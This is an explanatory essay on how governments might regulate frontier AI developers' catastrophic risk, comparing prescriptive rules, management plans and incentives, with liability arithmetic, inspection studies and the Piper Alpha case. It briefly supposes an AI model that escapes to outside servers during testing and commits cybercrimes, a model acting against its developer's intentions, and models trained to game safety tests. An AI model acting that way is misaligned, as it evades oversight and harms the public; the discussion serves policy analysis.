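# Incentives and prescriptive rules in regulating how AI developers manage catastrophic risk

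## Rules, incentives and why AI developers may spend too little on safety

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and some of these abilities could help cause a catastrophe. Governments have two broad ways to get developers to guard against this. They can list the precautions a developer must take, or they can set penalties, rewards and costs so that a developer gains by finding precautions that work and loses by neglecting them.

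Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that no single company could pay for it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes two ways AI could cause such harm. People could misuse a model, for instance to design a new biological weapon or to disable power grids and financial networks. A model could also act against its developer's intentions in a sensitive setting such as military strategy. Friedman cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage. He also cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent. Nobody can check these opinions against past disasters, because AI has never caused such an event.

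A developer describes the dangers its models pose, and what it will do about them, in a safety plan, which laws and companies also call a safety framework. Writing a plan takes little effort, but acting on it can mean delaying a release or giving safety researchers computing power that would otherwise go to the next model. A company will do more of this when it has something to gain.

### Four kinds of regulation

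One danger, for example, is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A thief who copied them could run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards. A government could try to prevent this in four ways.

A prescriptive rule requires a specified precaution, whatever its effect in a particular case. For example, the law might require every developer to encrypt its model weights and have two employees approve any copying of them. An inspector checks for the listed precautions and penalises a company that lacks them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes this as the traditional and most widely used approach.

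Performance-based regulation sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. For example, the government might hire skilled hackers each year and require that a developer's defences hold out against them for a month. The developer could pass by using encryption, an isolated data centre or a technique legislators had not considered. The required result can also be less exact. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle for the industry, but a developer and an inspector could argue at length about whether a given system meets it.

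Under management-based regulation, the company must assess its own risks, write a plan for managing them and follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) lists the usual contents of such a plan: the hazards, the steps to reduce them, procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, staff training, and a way to evaluate the plan. An AI developer would have to consider who might try to steal its model weights (a foreign intelligence service, say, or a bribed employee) and how, choose its defences and keep the plan up to date. According to Clark and Hadfield, the company incurs a penalty if it fails to produce the plan or follow it. A developer that wrote and followed a plan would not have broken such a rule if its weights were stolen anyway.

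Incentive-based regulation makes a company's costs or rewards depend on how much risk the company creates or how well it controls that risk. The government might charge each developer a yearly fee that is lower the longer hired hackers take to break into its systems. Or it might make the developer pay for any harm thieves cause with its model weights. Neither arrangement specifies how strong the defences must be, so a developer could choose weak ones and bear the expense.

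People use these labels loosely. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) points out that rules requiring a management system are sometimes called "performance-based", although they require a process. Two questions clear up most of the confusion: whether a rule commands a means or an end, and whether it aims at one component of a problem or the whole problem. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the work of a committee advising the US government, bases its classification on these questions. Compulsory encryption is a means aimed at one component, while a plan covering every route to theft is a means aimed at the whole problem. In presenting the framework, Coglianese groups liability for harm with commands to achieve an end for the whole problem, alongside general duties such as avoiding a transport accident.

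A fine for breaking a prescriptive rule is also an incentive. If encryption costs $2 million and the fine for going without it is $10 million, a company that expects inspectors to catch it will encrypt. Incentives also require monitoring. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a regulator who taxes pollution or issues tradable permits must still measure what each firm does. All four kinds of regulation therefore give or take away money or permissions based on something an official can observe. They differ in whether the penalty or reward depends on a listed step, a plan, a result or a level of risk.

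This choice determines what a developer has reason to improve. Suppose a developer has encrypted its weights as the law requires, but an engineer has left an unencrypted copy on a test server. A fine for missing encryption gives the company no reason to search for copies that aren't on the inspector's list. A penalty for lacking a plan gives it a reason to have one. A fee that rises with the success of hired hackers gives it a reason to find the test server before they do, if the hackers are good enough to find it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, think the choice is especially important for AI because legislators have trouble turning their aims into technical requirements, and even a model's designers cannot foresee all its uses.

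The proviso about the hackers is hard to meet. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* treats three needs separately: an agreed account of what counts as safe enough, a reason for developers to meet it, and proof that they have. To give developers a reason, he prefers a federal fine for violating a specific set of standards, combined with encouragement to report mistakes honestly. He would also enlist government and corporate purchasers, investors, insurers and consumers, and use the conditions attached to imports of restricted computer chips. Any of these could favour a safer developer, but without proof of safety they would favour whichever developer describes its safety work most persuasively.

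### Why private motives fall short

Governments have reason to add penalties or rewards mainly when developers' own interests don't lead them to take enough care. Several features of the industry pull those interests away from the public's.

The plainest reason AI developers may spend too little on safety is that much of the harm would fall on outsiders. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that harm customers from those that harm other people. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the article argues for compulsory insurance. When an AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's systems, the client can take its business elsewhere, and the developer loses revenue. Trout contrasts this with a model that escapes to outside servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims never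 bought anything from the developer, so they have no business to take elsewhere. Unless the law makes the developer pay, it won't bear most of their losses.

Competition also discourages spending on safety. The first company to market a much more capable model may win a disproportionate share of customers and easier access to capital. Computing power and staff used for safety work are unavailable for that race. Friedman likens the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down but would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of the developer xAI, who said that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that others would build them regardless: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant." Clark and Hadfield identified the same problem while Clark was working at OpenAI.

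Many of these companies also run at a loss, and that changes which kind of failure their managers fear. Trout draws on the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who modelled firms that could fail because of either a lawsuit or weak profits. Firms that mainly fear a lawsuit take more care, sometimes more than society would want, while firms that mainly fear weak profits take less, since every dollar spent on care brings that failure nearer. A young developer that is spending its investors' money quickly, and that will lose their support if it falls behind, looks much more like the second kind of firm.

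It is harder to establish how much this has reduced actual spending, and the argument that developers underinvest in safety rests more on reasoning about their motives than on evidence about their budgets. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group that wants tax relief for safety work, relies on two episodes at OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised 20 percent of its computing budget to a new "superalignment" team for safety research, then disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2024 it reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model to keep its lead in the market. Two episodes at one company are not enough to establish how an industry divides its budget. Trout adds a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples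 included everyday harms such as biased decisions, which he reads as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. But the researchers were giving their opinion of what deserves priority, which is not evidence of what any developer spends.

Part of that reasoning concerns research that rivals can copy. Alignment tools, meaning methods for keeping a model's behaviour in line with its developer's intentions, are often software or ideas. One company's use of them doesn't stop others from using them, and anyone can imitate them once they are public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a discovery would cost $300 million and spare each of five developers $100 million in expected losses. Together they would gain $500 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. Trout makes an exception for safety research that also improves the product. For example, developers have put great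 effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings steer a model's answers, because it makes chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. He expects too little spending on exploratory work, such as entirely new ways of building systems that engineers could prove safe.

AI developers also partly share a reputation. An AI disaster comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would hurt careful and careless developers alike, so when a careful company spends money to protect its reputation, its rivals benefit too.

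### Inability to pay, and a model of how much a company spends

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to the value of its assets. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability exactly like one with a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on safety. An AI developer likewise decides whether to build or release a model at all, and how much care to take if it does.

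The decision about care fits into one line. Let x be what the company spends on prevention, p(x) the chance of disaster after that spending, D the damage and W the company's wealth. The company chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) · min(D, W)

The expression min(D, W) means whichever of the two is smaller. Society bears all the damage, so it wants the company to minimise a different sum:

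x + p(x) · D

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball in which a malicious user carries out a cyberattack with an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is p(x) = 1% × e^(−x/$1 billion), where x is spending on safety. With no spending the chance is 1 percent, and each further billion dollars removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. This curve is invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real one.

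Spending is best when one more dollar would reduce expected losses by exactly one dollar. Before any safety spending, society's expected loss is 1 percent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, and its best spending, in billions of dollars, is the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. The company's expected loss is 1 percent of $800 billion, or $8 billion, and its best spending is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. The company's choice leaves a 0.125 percent chance of disaster, about six times the 0.02 percent that society's choice leaves.

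| Who chooses | Spending on prevention | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $3.9 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion |
| Company worth $800 billion | $2.1 billion | 0.125% | $6.25 billion |
| Company worth $400 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.25% | $12.5 billion |
| Company worth $100 billion or less | nothing | 1% | $50 billion |

By spending less on prevention than is best for society, the company worth $800 billion saves about $1.8 billion but adds more than $5 billion to the expected damage. Another dollar of prevention would avert about $6.25 of expected damage, but only $1 of that would fall on the company. If D rises to $16 trillion, the pandemic figure, the best amount to spend for society rises to $5.1 billion, but the company still spends $2.1 billion.

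The $400 billion row reflects Baker's point that much of a company's market value is goodwill that would disappear in a disaster, so the company can lose less to a court than its share price suggests. The bottom row agrees with Shavell's general proof that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all. The exact threshold of $100 billion is only a result of the invented curve. The sixfold gap depends less on the details of that curve. With any curve of this shape, as long as the company spends something, the ratio of the two remaining risks is D divided by W, however likely the disaster was to begin with.

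These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, where a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing and so has more reason to take it. In the example, the company worth $800 billion would still do better by staying careless, at a total expected cost of about $3.1 billion, compared with $3.9 billion if it met the standard of full care. A company would have to be worth about $1.8 trillion to prefer full care, and a court would have to be able to determine what full care was.

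A government might respond by ordering the company to spend the missing $1.8 billion. Baker considers the possibility that money spent under compulsion buys only half as much safety per dollar as money a company spends for its own reasons. If so, the order in the example would reduce the risk only to 0.05 percent, two and a half times the level society wants. The company would have spent $3.9 billion and, judged by spending alone, would look like a company that had done enough. Inability to pay is one of the standard reasons for adding rules to liability. It is also a reason for requiring companies to hold insurance or minimum assets, which Shavell (2005) analysed as remedies.

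### What developers stand to lose

Ball concluded from his example that a company has "little incentive" to avoid a catastrophe. Baker objects that this goes too far, and the arithmetic supports his objection. Even acting purely in its own interest, the company in the example removes seven-eighths of the original risk. In a catastrophe, its owners would lose all future profits as well as the present assets, and a valuation of $800 billion already includes those profits.

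Trout goes further and concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem for the largest developers, which surprised him because he had earlier argued the opposite. He compared their finances in mid-2025 with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each have paid it. Several start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise new money quickly or fail. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if the law made them keep $20 billion in cash. This is good evidence that the race and the copying of research would hold down safety spending even at companies able to pay. It applies much less to larger disasters, because a loss of $5 trillion exceeded the market value of each company on Trout's list and would have left them all judgment-proof.

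Customers also put pressure on developers. Chatbots that invent facts annoy users, and banks won't trust them with important work, so a developer that fixed this would gain a large advantage. Trout assumes that developers spend heavily on it. The car industry suggests that buyers can come to value safety even when carmakers believe they don't. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from them. Henry Ford II reportedly complained about the executive behind the campaign: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Volvo bet on safety soon afterwards, effectively gave its three-point belt to the rest of the industry, and became one of the world's best-known car brands.

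A seat belt, though, protects the person who pays for the car. A bank that rents an AI model gets no better service if the developer has made the model useless to a terrorist. The bank also could not easily tell which developers had done so, because a customer will almost certainly see no disaster whether the chance of one is 0.02 percent or 0.125 percent.

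## When fixed rules work and when they fail

The main attraction of prescriptive rules is that a government inspector, unlike a customer, can check before any harm occurs whether a developer has taken the required precautions. Prescriptive rules are also clear. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, in *From Principles to Rules*, compare a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". A driver knows in advance what the limit allows, and a speed camera can enforce it, whereas the instruction leaves the driver and the police to argue afterwards about what speed was reasonable.

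Rules also work on a company that could not pay for a disaster. The company in the earlier example is worth $800 billion, so it could not pay for $5 trillion of damage. Full care would leave it about $1 billion worse off, because it would spend an extra $1.8 billion to reduce its expected losses by only about $0.8 billion. Suppose the law required full care, and inspectors caught one violator in ten. A fine of about $10 billion, which the company could pay, would then make compliance the cheaper choice.

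A rule that binds every developer also reduces the pressure on them to race. If all of them must delay a release for a month of testing, none loses a month to its rivals. But a developer in a country outside the law's reach could still gain a month on them.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

Rules can reduce harm when somebody enforces them, and some of the better evidence comes from factories and other dangerous workplaces. The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit firms that have just had an accident. Injuries at those firms often fall soon afterwards anyway, since the year of the accident was unusually bad. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some firms in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*,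 Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 17.7 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or closed more often. Levine (2012) told Congress that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers had studied.

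The researchers did not have the full list the agency had drawn from, so they could not choose comparison firms at random and instead matched them by industry, region and size. A review by the US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

The same team later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces to inspect by true lottery from 13,251 of the country's more dangerous ones. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, serious injuries fell by only 3 percent at workplaces the lottery chose, or 4 percent at those inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but the estimate is conservative because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces the lottery had passed over.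 In the published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) put the effect at 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. They calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good.

These studies compared visited firms with unvisited firms under the same rules, so they did not compare rules with incentives. But the Californian employers already had a financial reason to prevent injuries. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, which suggests that some firms had neglected precautions that were in their own interest. An incentive only works if the company notices what it could gain. Levine thought the inspectors might have got firms to fix violations,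 given them useful information or made them think about safety.

The average firm in the Californian study had 34 employees, and an inspector who has seen hundreds of similar plants may well know more about their hazards than the owner does. An inspector who visits OpenAI or Google is likely to know less about the hazards than the company does. An AI regulator also could not measure whether its rules prevent catastrophes, as Levine's team measured whether inspections reduced injuries, because there have been no AI catastrophes.

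### Why frontier AI is hard to regulate by rule

To write a good rule, a regulator has to know which precautions work. Developers employ many of the leading AI safety researchers, pay them far more than universities can and give them full access to the newest models. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, by contrast, at first knew more than the industry did because the US military had developed the technology. Their detailed rules still did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles, partly because the rules had come to seem too burdensome.

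AI methods also change quickly. Schuett and colleagues give "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback" as an example of a specific rule. A law with that wording would require developers to keep using the method after someone found a better one, and would give them no reward for looking for one.

Legislators have had similar trouble deciding which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶. The amount of computing used in training only roughly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates how dangerous it is. A threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model trained with little computing and cover a harmless one trained with a lot.

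The third difficulty is box-ticking, where a company satisfies the wording of a rule without reducing the risk. Volkswagen went further and cheated, installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. If a rule required AI developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, a developer could legally run a weak test, file the result and release the model regardless. If legislators specified the test, the developer could train the model to pass it and learn little about whether the model would help a terrorist who phrased the question differently.

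Rules do encourage box-ticking, but this is a weaker objection to some rules than to others. Two-person approval for copying model weights is hard to fake and would prevent some thefts even at a company that resented it. The objection is strongest for rules that require a company to look for problems, because a company that would rather not find any can always look carelessly.

### Shavell's test

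In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four considerations for deciding whether a government should rely on liability or regulate safety directly: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Liability is only one kind of incentive, but most others share its main strength, which is that the company decides how to reduce the risk and usually knows more than the government about how to do so.

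Frontier AI developers know more about the dangers of their own models than regulators do, which favours incentives over fixed rules. Suppose one developer's model is unusually good at biology and another's at breaking into computers. A regulator who could not tell them apart would require the same precautions for both, and each company would spend money on the wrong danger. If each had to pay for the harm its own model caused, it would have reason to work on the right one. This advantage is only relative, because no penalty can make a company guard against a danger it has not imagined.

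The case for rules is stronger for the largest harms, since a big enough disaster would cause more damage than even the richest developers could pay for. It is also stronger when developers are likely to escape a lawsuit. Trout expects that developers would often avoid liability when AI systems from several companies interact and cause harm together, because courts would struggle to establish which company was responsible. In the extreme case of human extinction, no courts would remain, and an expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, observes that the developer responsible would face no liability. Developers would still want to stay alive, but the law would give them no further reason to prevent extinction.

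Administrative cost is the least decisive of the four. Shavell (2012) notes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has occurred, while courts applying negligence examine a company's conduct only after harm. Suppose, to use invented figures, that inspections cost $1,000 a year, a trial costs $50,000, and a firm has one accident in a thousand years. Inspections then cost twenty times as much as trials on average. Avoiding that expense would be worthwhile with thousands of small firms and small accidents. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their worst accidents could cost trillions, so even very expensive inspections would be worth paying for if they worked. A shortage of qualified inspectors is a bigger constraint than the cost of inspections.

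Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that create significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI fits that description, but governments do not know about many of the precautions it needs, so they cannot usefully require them. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), showed that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care, because regulators know too little about the risk, while companies may be unable to pay for the harm or may never be sued. Using both together generally works better than using either alone. For AI, this suggests fixed rules for the few precautions that outsiders already understand, such as protecting model weights, and incentives for the rest. Those incentives would have to work even on a company that could not pay for a catastrophe.

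### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose a different way to deal with the shortage of knowledge. Governments would begin with broad legal principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and make the requirements more specific as regulators learn what works. A developer might meet the duty by writing and following a good safety plan. Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as which kinds of information developers must report about their models.

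The proposal depends on close supervision. Before releasing a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Regulators would need the power to inspect the company and correct inadequate practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent experts would test the models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. Schuett and colleagues also want governments to urgently build their own expertise, so that they can eventually judge a safety case without outside help.

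Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and in other dangerous industries the regulator has usually done this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect the chance of a catastrophic equipment failure to be about one in a billion per hour of flight. Drug regulators decide whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks before a company may sell it. A government could set an acceptable level of risk for AI and still leave the methods to developers. If it left the level to them as well, a company that spent too little on safety could declare the remaining risk acceptable. Measuring the risk would be much harder than in aviation, where engineers can test individual parts and learn from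 millions of flights.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and its authors accept that more rules might be better if any of them is wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are new. They believe that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public's. They think regulators lack expertise and information but would find it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. They also expect developers to cope with legal uncertainty.

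Several of these look at least as sound in 2026 as they did in 2024. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues could cite studies in which existing models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. A detailed rule based on the earlier studies would have been out of date within a year. Developers can also bear legal uncertainty more easily now. The 2024 proposal described companies worth billions of dollars, and in Baker's 2026 example, Anthropic is worth $800 billion.

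The proposal assumes that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They have the staff and models to do so, but they also need a reason. Schuett and colleagues expect broad principles to encourage companies to invest in better methods, because the companies could choose how to comply. But rivals could still copy the methods that a company develops.

The two assumptions about regulators are also in some tension. Judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it, but a safety case could be misleading because the company never ran a particular test, and a regulator with limited expertise might not notice the omission. Schuett and colleagues would let regulators call on independent experts, which would help if those experts had enough access and did not depend on the developers for work. Of the seven assumptions, the proposal depends most on the one that regulators can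 judge developers' safety work, and Schuett and colleagues offer little evidence for it.

Developers' incentives still appear to differ from the public's. The same expert comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes "privatized profits but socialized harms", although this is an opinion. Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether rules or principles handle this problem better, because companies with the wrong incentives might exploit loopholes in rules but might also interpret principles to suit themselves. Both seem likely. A developer that gains nothing from reducing a risk will look for the cheapest way to comply with either kind of law, and more flexible wording would not give it a reason to reduce the risk.

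### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule can also change what companies do for one another. Many businesses build products on a model they rent from a developer. A hospital supplier, for example, might adapt a general-purpose model to answer patients' questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how regulating only the supplier could make the product less safe than having no rule at all, even though the supplier knows how people will use it.

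In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The developer moves first and raises it from zero to *a*. The downstream firm then raises it from *a* to *s*, the level of the finished product. Each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *s*, and the two companies agree in advance how to share it. With an equal split, their profits are:

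developer: s/2 − a²

downstream firm: s/2 − (s − a)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, the point at which a little more would cost it as much as it earned, so the product reaches 0.50. Suppose the law requires the downstream firm to bring the product to 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can now do nothing and leave all the work to the firm. The firm would spend 0.240 to earn 0.245, a small profit, so it complies and stops at exactly 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245.

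The table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to several minimum levels, or floors, with revenue split equally throughout.

| Floor for developer | Floor for downstream firm | Developer's level (a) | Final safety (s) | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
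| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.49 reduces safety only from 0.50 to 0.49, but a floor of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 does not reduce safety, because the developer would lose too much revenue by leaving the product at the legal minimum. A floor above 0.50 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the downstream firm reduces safety however the two companies share the revenue, provided that each gets some of it and costs rise with the square of the effort. In their version of the 0.49 case, the companies also renegotiate their shares. The developer then takes 88 percent of the revenue and the firm makes no profit, but safety still ends at 0.49.

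A floor of 0.25 on the developer removes the problem, because the developer can no longer pass all the work to the downstream firm, and safety returns to 0.50. Higher floors on both companies can double safety and also make both richer, as the bottom row shows. A simple promise could not achieve this, because once the developer had raised safety to 0.50, the downstream firm would do best by stopping at 0.75. The downstream firm would then earn 0.313 and the developer 0.125, which is less than the developer made without any agreement. A law that binds both companies lets each rely on the other, as a rule does for rivals in a race.

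Whether real companies would behave this way is uncertain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research review, notes that few people have tried to quantify the effects of AI regulation. Tsoy is one who has, and his model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does not show the harmful effect. In it, one developer sells to several competing firms, and both the developer and the firms can make the AI safer by collecting more training data. A floor on either the developer or the firms never lowers total investment in safety, although a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

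Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost formula and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares before anyone invests, so a developer that does less work still collects its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, so a developer that has saved its customers some work can charge them for it. To judge which model is more realistic, a government could start by checking how prices are set in real contracts between developers and their customers.

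Neither model describes catastrophic risk. Tsoy explicitly excludes it and assumes that the government enforces its rules perfectly. Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay for safety, which is doubtful when the danger is to other people. If customers paid nothing for protection against a catastrophe and the developer had no other reason to provide it, the developer would make no effort that a weak rule could reduce. The models are more useful as a warning about whom to regulate. A travel agency that rents a chatbot can train it not to give customers bad legal advice, but it cannot stop a thief from copying the model's weights at the developer's data centre, so a rule against that theft has to bind the developer.

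## Requiring developers to write and follow their own safety plans

Management-based regulation deals with officials' lack of knowledge by requiring each company to write its own precautions. Coglianese and Lazer think this suits problems where officials cannot easily measure the result they want, and where companies differ too much or change too quickly for one set of precautions to fit all. Frontier AI meets both conditions. But the same conditions can make it hard for officials to tell a good plan from a bad one.

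### What makes a company plan well

Since the late 1990s, US regulators have required meat and seafood processors to write their own safety plans. A processor charts its production line and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage. It chooses the points where it can control those hazards and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then writes down how often staff will check the limits and what they will do if one is not met. An AI developer worried about biological weapons would similarly decide what kinds of help from a model would be dangerous, choose tests for them, and state which results would lead it to add safeguards or delay a release.

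A food company has some reason to look for hazards, because customers avoid products that make people ill. But investigators often cannot trace an illness to one plant, so the company bears only part of the cost. It therefore has a reason to leave out of its safety plan any hazard that would be expensive to fix and that an inspector probably wouldn't notice. This is a serious weakness, since the company was asked to write the plan because it knows about hidden hazards. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them. In 42 cases, the list of hazards was incomplete.

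A company that lists every hazard may still choose the cheapest controls, so somebody has to judge whether those controls are good enough. Canadian regulators must approve a fish processor's plan before the company can use it. American regulators had too few staff to do this and visited each processor about once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Meat inspectors worked in every plant but generally lacked the training to judge a plan's design. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review all the plans. A regulator could read every frontier AI developer's plan in weeks because there are so few developers, but it would need staff who could recognize when a plan leaves out a necessary test.

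The last step is to make the company follow its plan, though some companies will do so without pressure. A Massachusetts law requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of the factories had carried out at least some of their ideas, presumably because using fewer chemicals often saves money.

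Coglianese and Lazer use a calculation to explain when requiring a company to plan can lead it to make changes willingly. Suppose planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a change that would save the company $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, so the company won't do it voluntarily if it costs $150,000. If a law requires the company to plan, it may find the change, which it will then choose to make.

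Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning reveals a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, even before the cost of planning. The company would rather not look for such a change, and has a reason to hide one if it finds it. A law that only makes companies follow their plans can therefore discourage honest planning. Regulators have to check both planning and acting when companies gain little from either, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common situation. Protection against AI catastrophes mostly fits this description, since most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

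Food became safer after the planning rules took effect, despite poor compliance. The share of meat samples containing *Salmonella* fell by 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. The Department of Agriculture also tested meat for bacteria, which gave companies a reason to reduce contamination as well as complete their paperwork.

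### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

Britain has required plans of this kind for offshore oil and gas platforms, where one accident can kill many people. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, Occidental Petroleum's oil and gas platform off Scotland, restarted a pump. They did not know that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance and fitted a metal cover that wasn't tight. Flammable liquid escaped as vapour and exploded. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas through the pipelines, and one of the gas pipelines burst about twenty minutes after the explosion. The disaster killed 167 people.

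Occidental had a written system of work permits that should have warned the night shift about the missing valve. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that workers routinely departed from it. A government inspector who visited the platform the month before the accident had not noticed this. Cullen judged such inspections too superficial to test safety well. The detailed regulations of the time also covered equipment piece by piece, so a company could comply without working out how a fire might spread across a whole platform.

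Cullen made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Over the following years, it replaced many detailed rules with broader goals. Regulations made in 1992 also required the operator of every installation to submit a safety case, which had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that the operator had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable and that its management could keep them that low. "Reasonably practicable" means that a company must keep adding precautions until the cost of another would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

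An installation could not operate until the regulator had accepted its safety case, though existing platforms had until late 1995 to obtain acceptance. A company with a poor plan therefore risked losing its income from the platform, which could easily exceed any likely fine. Once the case was accepted, an operator that did not follow the procedures in it committed an offence.

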